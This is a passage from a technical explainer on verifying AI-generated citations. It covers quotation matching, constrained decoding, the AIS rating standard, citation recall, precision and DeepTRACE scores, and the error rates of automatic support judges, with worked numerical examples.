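A check that allows ellipses accepts the honest abridgement, but also the false statement about sick leave. Limiting the length of the gap would exclude that statement, but not "We did … find that standing desks reduce sick leave", where the ellipsis replaces only the word "not". No search can catch the last two quotations in the table, because their words appear on the page in that order. If the program has recorded where the match is, it can at least extend the quotation to whole sentences, which restores the "not" and the mention of knee problems.

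Some matchers accept quotations that are not exact. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) includes code that labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity to a passage is at least 0.8. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. The versions of the sick leave sentence with and without "not" have a similarity of 2 × 49 / (53 + 49), or 0.96, so they would count as an exact match despite their opposite meanings. The code also compares the quotation with the entire passage, so an exact quotation that makes up a quarter of the passage would score 0.4 and be labeled "inaccurate".

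Asking a language model to check the match is no safer. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, examined difficult cases in which GPT-5 had wrongly approved a citation for a passage containing a word-for-word quotation. In 92 per cent of them, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a simple text search would have flagged the error.

### How exactly models quote

Many current models quote exactly when told to, but smaller ones often don't. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines and attach a short quotation to each claim. A quotation passed if it matched the cited section either exactly, after normalising, or with an ellipsis in the middle. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed, and 11 of the 14 models had a pass rate above 94 per cent. Claude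 Haiku 4.5 had a pass rate of 69 per cent, and about a third of its passes depended on normalising. Another language model judged that only 37 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims were fully supported by their quotations, although all of those quotations had passed.

Results also vary with the task and the instructions. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered 67 veterinary questions and gave line numbers with each quotation. GPT-5.4's quotations exactly matched the cited lines 80 per cent of the time, or 93 per cent if ellipses were allowed. On the medical guidelines, 94 per cent of the same model's quotations were exact, and none passed only because ellipses were allowed.

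Mistral Small 4 did worst on the veterinary questions. Only 42 per cent of its quotations were on the lines it cited, and another 8 per cent were elsewhere in the same source. Kartáč and colleagues used a language model to sort the quotations that didn't match, and 89 of the 100 labels they checked by hand were right. About 23 per cent of Mistral's quotations were faithful paraphrases, and more than 14 per cent were fabrications. For the other five models, most of the failures were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. A failed match therefore doesn't prove that the model invented the quotation, but it is a reason to check the page.

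### Preventing misquotation

A developer can also use constrained decoding to prevent misquotation. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary and choosing among the likely ones. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a rule before the model chooses. In GopherCite, the rule depends on which part of the template the model is writing. The claim may contain any token, the title must be that of a retrieved document, and the quotation must be an exact string from the retrieved text.

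Suppose GopherCite is quoting the trial report and has written "the standing-desk group reported less". Those words appear once in the report, followed by "lower", so the model must now write "lower" or end the quotation, even if it gave "sick" the highest score.

Menick and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning but without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75 per cent of the time. They still needed to check quotations afterwards, because their constraint software was an unfinished prototype. During reinforcement learning, a program compared each quotation with the source, ignoring capitalization, and lowered the answer's score if they differed. It also penalized very short quotations, because a single common word would match almost any page. The team allowed quotations that left out text. One of the worked examples they gave the original Gopher contains the quotation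 "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation", which joins the subject of one sentence to the end of another. The splice is fair in this case because the second sentence is also about the balance sheet.

A constraint guarantees that the words come from the source, but the model can still copy the wrong words. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three small open-weight models to reproduce long passages from contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random strings. On average, 52 per cent of the outputs were exactly right. Some models made errors mid-passage, such as writing a small "p" for a capital one, while others ran past the end or stopped too early. Restricting the models to continuations found in the source improved results on code but left the average at 52 per cent, because the models still had no indication of where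 a passage should start and stop. Training the models on these tasks, without any constraint, raised the average to 91 per cent.

*PEER* (2022), which describes a model for editing text, found the same limit earlier. Two versions of the model could not quote at all without constrained decoding and a fixed opening for their output. Even with both aids, the main version's quotations were no closer to the correct ones than the document's first few words were.

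Constrained decoding requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which chatbot users don't have. Matching the quotation afterwards requires only the answer and the source page, so a newspaper or a university can do it for any system. But matching can only reject a quotation that isn't in the source, and someone still has to find a better one.

Citation interfaces remove the need for the model to copy quotations. In Anthropic's version, the model writes a short reference to one or more sentences of a supplied document, and software looks up the text and its position. If the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a citation of the second sentence covers characters 20 to 35, counting from zero. For PDFs, the software gives page numbers instead of character positions, and it can't cite scans that contain no extractable text. Anthropic states that the feature never returns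 a citation to a document or location that the developer did not supply.

This prevents miscopying and some misleading cuts. In plain text and PDFs, the smallest unit the model can cite is a sentence, so a citation to the trial report's finding on sick leave would include the word "not". A warning in the next sentence would still be missing unless the model cited that sentence too.

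## Judging whether a passage supports a claim, and scoring the answer

After a program finds a quotation in its source, somebody still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim. Careful readers can disagree about this, so a study needs a rule that all its raters can apply consistently. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a rule that later studies adopted, and calls a sentence that passes it "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS).

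### The "according to" test

A rater puts "according to this source" in front of the claim and asks whether the result is accurate. Formally, evidence *P* supports a statement *s* if "a generic hearer" would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. The evidence can be a sentence, several paragraphs or a table.

Suppose the claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out, and the evidence is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so the paragraph supports the claim. Other inferences are harder to classify. A passage that gives the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) supports the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if the reader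 already knows that these films make up the trilogy. The definition leaves such cases to the rater.

The instructions for raters are strict about details. If the passage gives the New York subway's opening date only as 1904, the claim that it opened in "late 1904" fails. A claim also fails if it is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context. Rashkin and colleagues also borrow a check from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, asking whether the source's author would accept the claim as an accurate account of the source.

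A rater can't apply the test to "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was that age. Rashkin and colleagues therefore have the rater judge the sentence's explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but makes sense without the rest of the conversation. If a user asks how old Harrison was when the album came out and the system replies "25 years old", the explicature is a full sentence saying that Harrison was 25 when that album came out.

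A sentence meets the AIS standard if four conditions hold:

1. The system provides evidence with it.
2. A reader can interpret it in context.
3. Its explicature is a statement, as opposed to a question or a command.
4. The explicature passes the "according to" test.

One of GopherCite's failures shows why the explicature matters. Asked for the most famous building in Rennes, the system answered "Rennes Cathedral" and quoted a passage that describes the cathedral as a Roman Catholic church and a listed monument. Menick and colleagues' raters judged this answer plausible but unsupported. Both words of the answer appear in the passage, but its explicature is that the cathedral is the most famous building in Rennes, and the passage contains nothing about fame.

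Whether a passage supports a claim can depend on when the answer was written. George Harrison died on 29 November 2001, so a passage with that date supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" in an answer from 2021 but not in one from 2010. Someone checking an answer later therefore needs to know when the system wrote it.

### Rating in two steps

Rashkin and colleagues ask the rater to make two judgments. The rater first reads the answer and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decides whether all of the answer is interpretable. The rater sees the source only if the answer passes this step, and then decides whether the source supports everything in the answer. The source is hidden at first because someone who has just read a page about Harrison will fill in who "he" is, even if the answer leaves this unclear.

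After training, nine full-time raters in Hyderabad judged the examples, with five raters judging each one. The table shows the share of rater pairs that agreed, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Material | Interpretable? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a conversation | 96%, 0.91 | 89%, 0.76 |
| Chat about Wikipedia topics | 93%, 0.60 | 88%, 0.79 |
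| News summaries | 80%, 0.46 | 89%, 0.69 |
| Sentences describing a table | 95%, 0.84 | 92%, 0.74 |

On the second question, the raters agreed well with each other but less well with the researchers who had written the rules. Two of those researchers rated 50 conversational answers and 50 news summaries and settled their differences by discussion. Individual raters matched their verdicts on support 78 per cent of the time for the answers and 86 per cent for the summaries. On whether the summaries were interpretable, raters matched them 60 per cent of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance.

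Most of the disagreements were over vague wording, which the researchers judged more strictly than the raters did. In one case, the answer was about a charity founded by John Mayer, but the page's sentence about the founding gave only his surname. The raters accepted this, but the researchers did not. High agreement among raters shows that they apply a rule consistently, but they may be more or less strict than the people who wrote it.

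The standard is demanding even for human writers. Of the summaries that journalists wrote for their own news articles and raters could interpret, only 54 per cent passed. One summary said the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which the article did not mention, perhaps because the writer expected sports readers to know it. A claim can therefore fail the test because the writer left something out of the evidence, so a failure doesn't show that anyone made anything up.

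### When the rater knows better

Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and whether the answer is relevant to the question. By contrast, GopherCite's raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false.

If the researchers in the standing-desk trial had mixed up the two groups, their report would still support the claim about reduced pain under AIS's rule, but a GopherCite rater who had heard about the mistake would reject the claim. GopherCite's rule makes sense for training because developers don't want to reward claims that raters know are false. AIS is better for measurement because its results depend less on who does the rating.

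GopherCite's instructions also told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. A rater who knew that a quoted Wikipedia sentence was wrong therefore had conflicting instructions and no indication of which took priority.

GopherCite's rule can also be more lenient, because it depends on whether the evidence convinces the rater that the answer is true. When asked why Swiss watches are so sought after, GopherCite answered that it is because they cover the entire price range. It quoted a page stating that they cover that range, and the raters marked the answer as supported. But the quotation doesn't give the price range as the reason for the demand, so the claim would probably fail a strict "according to" test.

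### Dividing an answer into claims

A rater can judge an answer as a whole, sentence by sentence, or in smaller pieces. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, treat each sentence as one claim, both for simplicity and because linguistics has no clear definition of a claim. But a sentence often contains more than one claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8 per cent, either of which could be false while the other is true.

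The score depends on how the answer is divided into claims. The standing-desk answer has two sentences, a general one that the trial report doesn't support and a specific one that it does. Scored by sentence, half of the answer is supported. But the specific sentence can be split into four claims: the trial took place at a Dutch insurance company, the participants were office workers, those who switched desks reported less pain, and the reduction was reported after twelve weeks. If the report supports all four, the same answer scores four out of five, or 80 per cent, on the same evidence. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) makes the same point about an automatic score for factual accuracy, which can vary with the method used to split the same text.

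Splitting an answer can also add information that the answer never contained, or lose a false claim. If someone splits the sentence about Swiss watches into "Swiss watches are sought after" and "Swiss watches cover the entire price range", they lose the "because", which is the part that the page doesn't support. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), the pieces should cover everything in the original, contain nothing that the original doesn't support, and not overlap. If they overlap, one easy claim could be counted several times and raise the answer's score.

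Splitting a sentence into pieces does not necessarily make the verdict on the whole more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a test in which automatic checkers judged each claim in two to four pieces and accepted it only if every piece passed. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, the other checkers' results were mixed, and checking cost two to four times as much. A better reason to split is to show the reader which part of a sentence lacks support.

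### Partial and joint support

Rashkin and colleagues give no credit for partial support. In their example, an answer lists six basketball players as four-time winners of an award, but the source confirms only two of them, so the answer fails. Liu and colleagues apply the same yes-or-no standard to whole sentences, but they rate each citation as giving full, partial or no support. Raters can also record that they can't open the cited page, or that it contains evidence both for and against the claim.

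Some claims need more than one source. Liu and colleagues give the example of the claim that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole claim, but together they do. Raters judge such cases as if all the cited pages were one. This is fair to an answer that combines evidence, though a reader has to open every link to check it. NPR's question about the author is harder to apply here, since neither author wrote about both benefits.

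In this study, pairs of raters agreed 82 per cent of the time on how far a citation supports a sentence, compared with 88 to 92 per cent for AIS. The difference doesn't show that one rule is clearer than the other, because Liu and colleagues hired crowd workers, gave them more than two options and had them read entire web pages.

### What needs a citation, and what a citation covers

Liu and colleagues require a citation for every statement about the external world, even "The sky is blue", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt questions, commands and statements about the speaker, so a system could avoid citing a claim by presenting it as a belief. "The moon landing was staged" needs a citation, but "I believe that the moon landing was staged" does not. WebGPT's raters accepted common knowledge as sufficient support, so they would count an uncited "The sky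 is blue" in WebGPT's favour, whereas Liu and colleagues would count it against the search engines they studied.

Later researchers disagree about whether every sentence needs a citation. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, require one for every sentence, since almost all the sentences in their models' answers contain information. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) builds on their scores but concludes that some statements don't need a citation.

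It can also be unclear which words a citation belongs to. Liu and colleagues assign it to the sentence in which it appears. If "Blueberries, cherries and grapes grow on trees" has a link after each fruit and a fourth after the full stop, they count all four as citations for the whole sentence. If a three-sentence paragraph has a single link at the end, they count the first two sentences as uncited, though a human writer may well mean the link to cover the whole paragraph. If the linked page supports all three sentences, the paragraph scores one out of three under their rule, but three out of three if the link is taken to cover the paragraph.

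*ALiiCE* (2024) accounts for where each citation appears in a sentence when scoring it. This gives lower recall and higher precision than scoring whole sentences, probably because each part of the sentence has to rely on its own citation, and each citation has to support only its own part.

Finally, the amount of text behind a citation varies. Gao and colleagues divide their sources into passages of 100 words, which are easier for people to check, while Liu and colleagues have raters search whole pages. A whole page is more likely to contain support for the rest of a claim that a passage only partly supports, or a warning that changes what the passage means.

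### Citation recall and precision

After these choices, a study has a list of claims, a list of citations and a verdict on each. Two scores summarize them. Citation recall measures how much of the answer has full support, and citation precision measures how many of the citations are useful:

Citation recall = claims that their cited sources, taken together, fully support / all claims that need a citation

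Citation precision = (*F* + *J*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their claim on their own. *J* is the number that support only part of their claim, in cases where the claim's citations together support all of it but none does so alone. In the cycling example, both citations count towards *J*. If the answer also cited a third page that covered both benefits, that citation would count towards *F*, and the other two would no longer count towards *J*.

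Neither score is enough by itself. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall, but almost all its citations would be irrelevant. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two scores, called F1, which is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gao and colleagues use the same recall in ALCE, their benchmark for answers with citations, but a program makes the judgements. For precision, a citation earns a point if the claim has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the claim on its own and the other citations still support the claim without it.

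If two pages each support the whole claim, both earn a point, even though one would be enough. Gao and colleagues allow this because writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as a piece of medical advice. These definitions are still in use, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to sources that include more than text.

The two versions of precision usually agree. But suppose a claim has two halves, and source A supports the first half while sources B and C each support the second. The formula of Liu and colleagues gives all three citations a point, for a precision of 100 per cent. The removal test gives a point only to A, for a precision of 33 per cent, because B and C can each be removed as long as the other remains. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test overlooks partial support, and *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*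 redefines precision because the test may penalize answers with many citations too heavily.

The removal test has an advantage when a claim depends on a calculation. If a claim gives the total running time of three films, and three pages each give the running time of one film, a rater might decide that none of the pages supports any part of the total. The removal test credits all three, because the total can't be calculated without every page.

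A system can also do well on both scores by copying. Gao and colleagues tried using the top search result as the answer and citing that same result, then did the same with only its first two sentences. Both versions had almost perfect citation scores. The benchmark's other measures detect the copying, because the full passage is unnaturally long for an answer and the two sentences leave out much of the requested information.

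The averaging method can also change the result. Suppose one answer has a single claim, which has full support, and another has nine claims, none of which has support. The two answers' recall scores average 50 per cent, but only one of the ten claims (10 per cent) has support.

### Scoring each claim against each source

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores search engines and deep research agents using two grids, each with a row for every claim and a column for every source the answer lists. In the citation grid, a cell contains 1 if the claim cites the source and 0 otherwise. In the support grid, a cell contains 1 if the source supports the claim on its own, whether or not the answer cites it there.

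Multiplying each cell of one grid by the matching cell of the other gives a 1 wherever a claim cites a source that supports it. The number of these matches is the top line of both scores:

Citation accuracy = matches / all 1s in the citation grid

Citation thoroughness = matches / all 1s in the support grid

Accuracy is the share of citations that are correct on their own, and thoroughness is the share of possible correct citations that the answer includes. Measuring thoroughness requires a verdict on every pair of claim and source, including pairs the answer doesn't cite. Reports from GPT-5's deep research mode averaged 142 claims and 18 sources, or about 2,600 pairs per report. A language model judges the pairs, and its verdicts on 100 pairs had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human raters.

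DeepTRACE also scores answers for one-sidedness and overconfidence, and has other measures based on the same grids. A source is uncited if its column in the citation grid is empty, and a claim is unsupported if its row in the support grid is empty. Before checking for unsupported claims, the researchers remove sentences that contribute nothing to the answer, such as "That's a great question!". They also estimate how many of the listed sources are necessary to support the claims.

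### One answer, two scores

Suppose an answer makes four claims and lists three sources, A, B and C. All four claims need a citation.

| Claim | Sources it cites | Sources that support it alone | Do its cited sources support it together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B | Yes |
| 2 | A and B | None (A and B each support half) | Yes |
| 3 | C | None | No |
| 4 | None | B | No, because it cites none |

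Claims 1 and 2 are fully supported by the sources they cite, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Of the four citations, the one for claim 1 fully supports it, the two for claim 2 jointly support it, and the one for claim 3 gives no support. Citation precision is therefore 3/4, or 75 per cent, under either definition, and F1 is 60 per cent.

The citation grid also contains four 1s. The support grid contains three, at A and B for claim 1 and at B for claim 4. Only the cell for claim 1 and A contains a 1 in both grids. Citation accuracy is therefore 1/4, or 25 per cent, and thoroughness is 1/3, or 33 per cent.

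The difference between 75 and 25 per cent comes entirely from claim 2. Liu and colleagues check whether A and B support it together, and count both citations as correct. DeepTRACE checks A and B separately, finds that neither supports the claim on its own, and counts both as wrong. Which method is more useful depends on whether the reader opens both links or only one, because each source contains half the evidence for claim 2.

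Two measures can give the same score but count different claims as supported. Under both citation recall and DeepTRACE's measure of unsupported statements, 50 per cent of the claims have support. But recall counts claims 1 and 2, while DeepTRACE counts claims 1 and 4. DeepTRACE includes claim 4 because source B, which the answer lists, supports it, even though the claim has no link to B.

Thoroughness also lowers the score for claim 1, because the answer cites A but not B. A reader needs only one good source to check that claim. If eight more pages in the list repeated the same fact, the answer would cite only one of ten sources for it, and thoroughness would fall further, though the answer would be no harder to check.

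Splitting claim 2 into two halves changes the scores again. The new scores depend on whether each half keeps only the source that supports it or keeps both sources.

| Treatment of claim 2 | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 2/4 (50%) | 3/4 (75%) | 1/4 (25%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Two claims, each with its own source | 3/5 (60%) | 3/4 (75%) | 3/4 (75%) | 3/5 (60%) |
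| Two claims, each with both sources | 3/5 (60%) | 3/6 (50%) | 3/6 (50%) | 3/5 (60%) |

After the split, accuracy equals precision because no claim depends on joint support any more. But if both links come at the end of the original sentence and the program attaches both to each half, two of the resulting pairs are wrong, and precision falls from 75 to 50 per cent. A study that splits sentences into smaller claims therefore needs a rule for dividing their citations.

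## Automatic judges of support: how they work, err and are used in training

Citation recall and precision require a verdict on every claim, and human verdicts are slow and expensive. According to *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), Liu and colleagues' raters cost about $15 an hour and judged about 15 examples in that time. DeepTRACE needed around 80,000 verdicts on support, which would have taken more than 5,000 hours at that pace. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues therefore used a support judge, a program that decides whether a passage supports a claim.

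### Entailment classifiers and prompted models

The older kind of judge is an entailment classifier. Researchers developed these classifiers for the general task of natural language inference, which is deciding whether one text implies another. To check a citation, a developer gives the classifier the passage and the claim, and it returns a probability that the passage implies the claim. The developer chooses the cut-off above which the passage counts as support.

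AutoAIS, an automatic version of Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test, works this way. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, write its verdict on a sentence *R* with cited passages *C* as:

*r* = NLI(concat(*C*), *R*)

Here "concat" joins the cited passages into one text. The result is 1 if the joined text implies the sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and the average over all sentences is citation recall. ALCE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, uses a classifier of this kind to compute its scores.

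An entailment classifier can't follow instructions, so a developer who wants a stricter one has to move the cut-off or retrain it. With a prompted language model, the developer can write the rule in the prompt. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the model the claim, the text of the cited page and a list of things to check, such as whether numbers and dates match. The model must answer 1 if the page supports the facts and 0 if the page contradicts or omits them, and give its reasons. One of their test claims calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The model answers 0 and describes the mismatch, which shows a reviewer where to look.

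Among the eight models Leung and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per verdict as GPT-OSS-120B. Developers can also fine-tune a small model on labelled examples. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose such a judge, the 3-billion-parameter AttrScore-3B, because it runs on a single graphics processor.

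### Sources that are too long

A cited page can be much longer than the text a small judge takes in at once. If the page is cut off after a fixed length, the judge rejects claims whose evidence comes later. Goo and colleagues warn that this inflates the apparent share of unsupported citations severalfold. They instead move a window along the source, so that support anywhere in the source counts.

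A sliding window introduces its own errors. If a judge wrongly accepts an irrelevant stretch of text 2 per cent of the time, and its mistakes on different stretches are independent, it has a 45 per cent chance of wrongly accepting at least one of 30 irrelevant stretches. The method can also miss support that is spread over distant parts of the source, and it will accept a claim based on one paragraph even if a later paragraph withdraws it.

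Text can also go missing before any model receives it. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) report an internal test of software that assembles the input for an answering model. In 118 of 221 selected cases, the software had dropped the text that contained the evidence. If a judge's input loses the evidence in the same way, its rejection shows only that the evidence was missing from the input.

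### How often judges agree with people

AttributionBench combines seven collections of claims that people had already labelled. Half the claims are supported, so guessing would be right about half the time. Li and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts with that label that are right, and recall is the share of claims with that label that the judge identifies correctly.

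| Judge | Four collections also used for training | Three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| T5-XXL-TRUE, an entailment classifier | 72.2 | 80.5 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 77.7 | 81.9 |
| AttrScore-FLAN-T5 (3B), fine-tuned on the benchmark | 77.7 | 84.2 |

A score of 80 means roughly one verdict in five is wrong. The averages also hide large differences between collections. GPT-4 scored 82.2 on short factual questions but only 59.2 on questions written by specialists in their own fields.

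The researchers examined 321 wrong verdicts from GPT-3.5. In 66 per cent of them, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man "became a traitor" because a passage said he had fallen out of favour with the regime. Another 26.8 per cent arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model had only an excerpt.

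Li and colleagues give the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002 as an example of such a mismatch, and write that the excerpt can't establish it. But the excerpt places Ireland's last finals 24 years before 2026, which is 2002, so the annotators' label was right. The model failed to do the subtraction, and Li and colleagues made the same mistake.

A stricter prompt that told GPT-3.5 to check every detail barely changed its overall accuracy, because the model wrongly accepted fewer claims but wrongly rejected more.

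*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported a better figure for GPT-4, an accuracy of about 85 per cent on answers from Microsoft's New Bing. The study warns that this result may have been biased because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4.

Newer models still make many errors, mostly by rejecting good citations. Leung and colleagues tested their eight judges on a long report covering 25 topics, in which they had corrupted about 60 per cent of the cited claims, for instance by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. The judges rejected about 86 per cent of the claims with the subtlest changes and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. But GPT-5.4-mini also rejected 18 per cent of the claims that had support, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47 per cent.

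The judges' agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but the confidence intervals for F1 overlap across all eight judges, so paying 49 times as much brought no clear advantage. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because six models proposed the labels before a person reviewed them, and two of those models were also among the eight judges. In the 115 cases where the six models disagreed about support, each matched the reviewer's final label only 43 to 67 per cent of the time.

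DeepTRACE's judge had a correlation of 0.62 with human raters. If half of the pairs were supported and the judge and the raters accepted equally many, that corresponds to 81 per cent agreement, similar to the other results. With only 100 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.48 to 0.73. A correlation can't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient, which matters when its verdicts are turned into a headline percentage.

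### When people and judges answer different questions

Xu and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no entailment verdict is the wrong measure of a citation. In their example, a science-fiction script cited for a sentence about inertia gets full marks because it supports the sentence, even though the system had also retrieved a better source. AutoAIS ignores sources that an answer could have cited but didn't. It also penalizes sentences that need no source, such as one that repeats the user's question or adds up numbers given two sentences earlier.

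Their alternative, CiteEval-Auto, first checks whether each sentence should cite the retrieved sources. It then lists changes that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one, and rates the sentence's citations based on these changes. Xu and colleagues compared it with human ratings of citation quality on a scale from 1 to 5, using 1,000 answers.

| Automatic score | Correlation per sentence | Correlation per answer |
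|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Recall from a GPT-4o judge that allows partial support | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CiteEval-Auto | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The raters were told to consider redundancy and credibility, which AutoAIS was never meant to measure. Its low correlation with their ratings therefore shows that a system could have a high AutoAIS score and still cite sources that readers consider poor, but it doesn't show that AutoAIS is bad at recognizing support.

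Other disagreements arise because the right label is unclear. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 1,749 labelled claims from 14 benchmarks, then re-examined 344 claims for which a model had given a well-reasoned verdict that differed from the label. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong and another 159 claims were ambiguous, together about 16 per cent of all the claims. One claim and its source use different names, "Red Devils" and "United", so the verdict depends on whether the reader knows that both can mean Manchester United.

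Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of the judges. MiniCheck, a small fine-tuned judge, fell from second to fifth out of nine, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, with a macro-F1 of 86. Before making these changes, Seo and colleagues had used a model to discard about 42 per cent of the original claims because they were hard to interpret alone, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." Real answers contain many such sentences, so judges probably do worse on real answers than on the cleaned set.

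Models tend to have difficulty with the same texts that people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text labelling in general, compares 13 models with one human annotator on texts that two other people had also labelled. In the more reliable studies, the models' agreement with that annotator averaged 0.89 where the other two people agreed with each other, and 0.66 where they didn't. Counting every disagreement with the annotator as a model's mistake therefore overstates the model's error rate.

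### The arithmetic of a judge's errors

Suppose an answer makes 100 claims and its citations support 80 of them. A judge accepts 90 per cent of the supported claims and 30 per cent of the unsupported ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsupported | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The judge's figure of 78 per cent is close to the true one because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Its individual verdicts are much less reliable, since 8 of the 22 claims it flags (36 per cent) are false alarms.

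Write *p* for the true share of supported claims, *a* for the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *b* for the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The reported share *q* is then:

*q* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* recovers the true share:

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In the example, this gives (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 80 per cent.

The same formula shows that judges make systems look more alike than they are, because it multiplies every real difference by *a* − *b*, here 0.6. If a better system supports 90 per cent of its claims, the judge reports 84 per cent. The real gap of ten points shrinks to six, which a small study could easily miss.

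To use the correction, researchers need good estimates of *a* and *b*, so they need people to label a sample of claims. If they estimated the 30 per cent from 50 unsupported claims, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 17 to 43 per cent. The corrected figure could then be anywhere from about 75 to 84 per cent, even if everything else were known exactly.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared, which can put the worse system ahead. Suppose system A supports 85 per cent of its claims, and its bad citations are obviously off topic, so the judge accepts only 10 per cent of them. System B supports 80 per cent of its claims, but its bad citations lead to pages on the right topic, and the judge accepts half of them. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of the supported claims from both systems, A scores 78 per cent and B scores 82 per cent.

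### Error rates from one dataset may not apply to another

Goo and colleagues measured five judges on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels. The last column applies the formula above to a system that supports 80 per cent of its claims.

| Judge | Accepts supported claims | Accepts unsupported claims | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 46% | 81% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 8% | 42% |
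| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% | 38% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 4% | 25% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier | 25% | 3% | 21% |

The differences come mainly from how high a score each judge requires before it counts a claim as supported. Given one supported and one unsupported claim, each picked at random, AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI all score the supported one higher 87 to 90 per cent of the time.

Goo and colleagues then ran all five judges on answers from research systems that cite scientific papers. AttrScore-3B flagged as few as 3 per cent of the citations, and DeBERTa-NLI flagged up to 18 per cent. In a sample of 300 cited sentences scored by three of the judges, another judge accepted 60 to 80 per cent of the citations that one had flagged. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge and procedure.

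Goo and colleagues attribute much of the higher rate to DeBERTa-NLI rejecting good citations, and they point out that it accepted only 25 per cent of supported claims on SciFact. That explanation is plausible, but the SciFact figure can't apply to the research answers. A judge that accepts 25 per cent of supported claims and 3 per cent of unsupported ones can't accept more than 25 per cent of any set, yet DeBERTa-NLI accepted over 80 per cent of the citations in those answers. Using the SciFact rates to correct its score would give a "true" share of support above 300 per cent. A correction needs human labels from the same kind of answers that the study is scoring.

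### Filtering and revising answers

A developer can run a judge before the user sees the answer and delete every claim it flags. In the example with 100 claims, this removes 14 unsupported claims and 8 supported ones, and 72 of the remaining 78 (92 per cent) are supported. If the same judge scored the shortened answer, its score would rise 22 points, from 78 to 100 per cent, although the true share of supported claims would rise only 12 points, from 80 to 92 per cent.

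Goo and colleagues let the developer choose what share of the unsupported citations to catch, and set the cut-off to match. They start with *n* citations known to be unsupported and sort them by the judge's score, from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of such citations, they use the score in position *k* as the cut-off:

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

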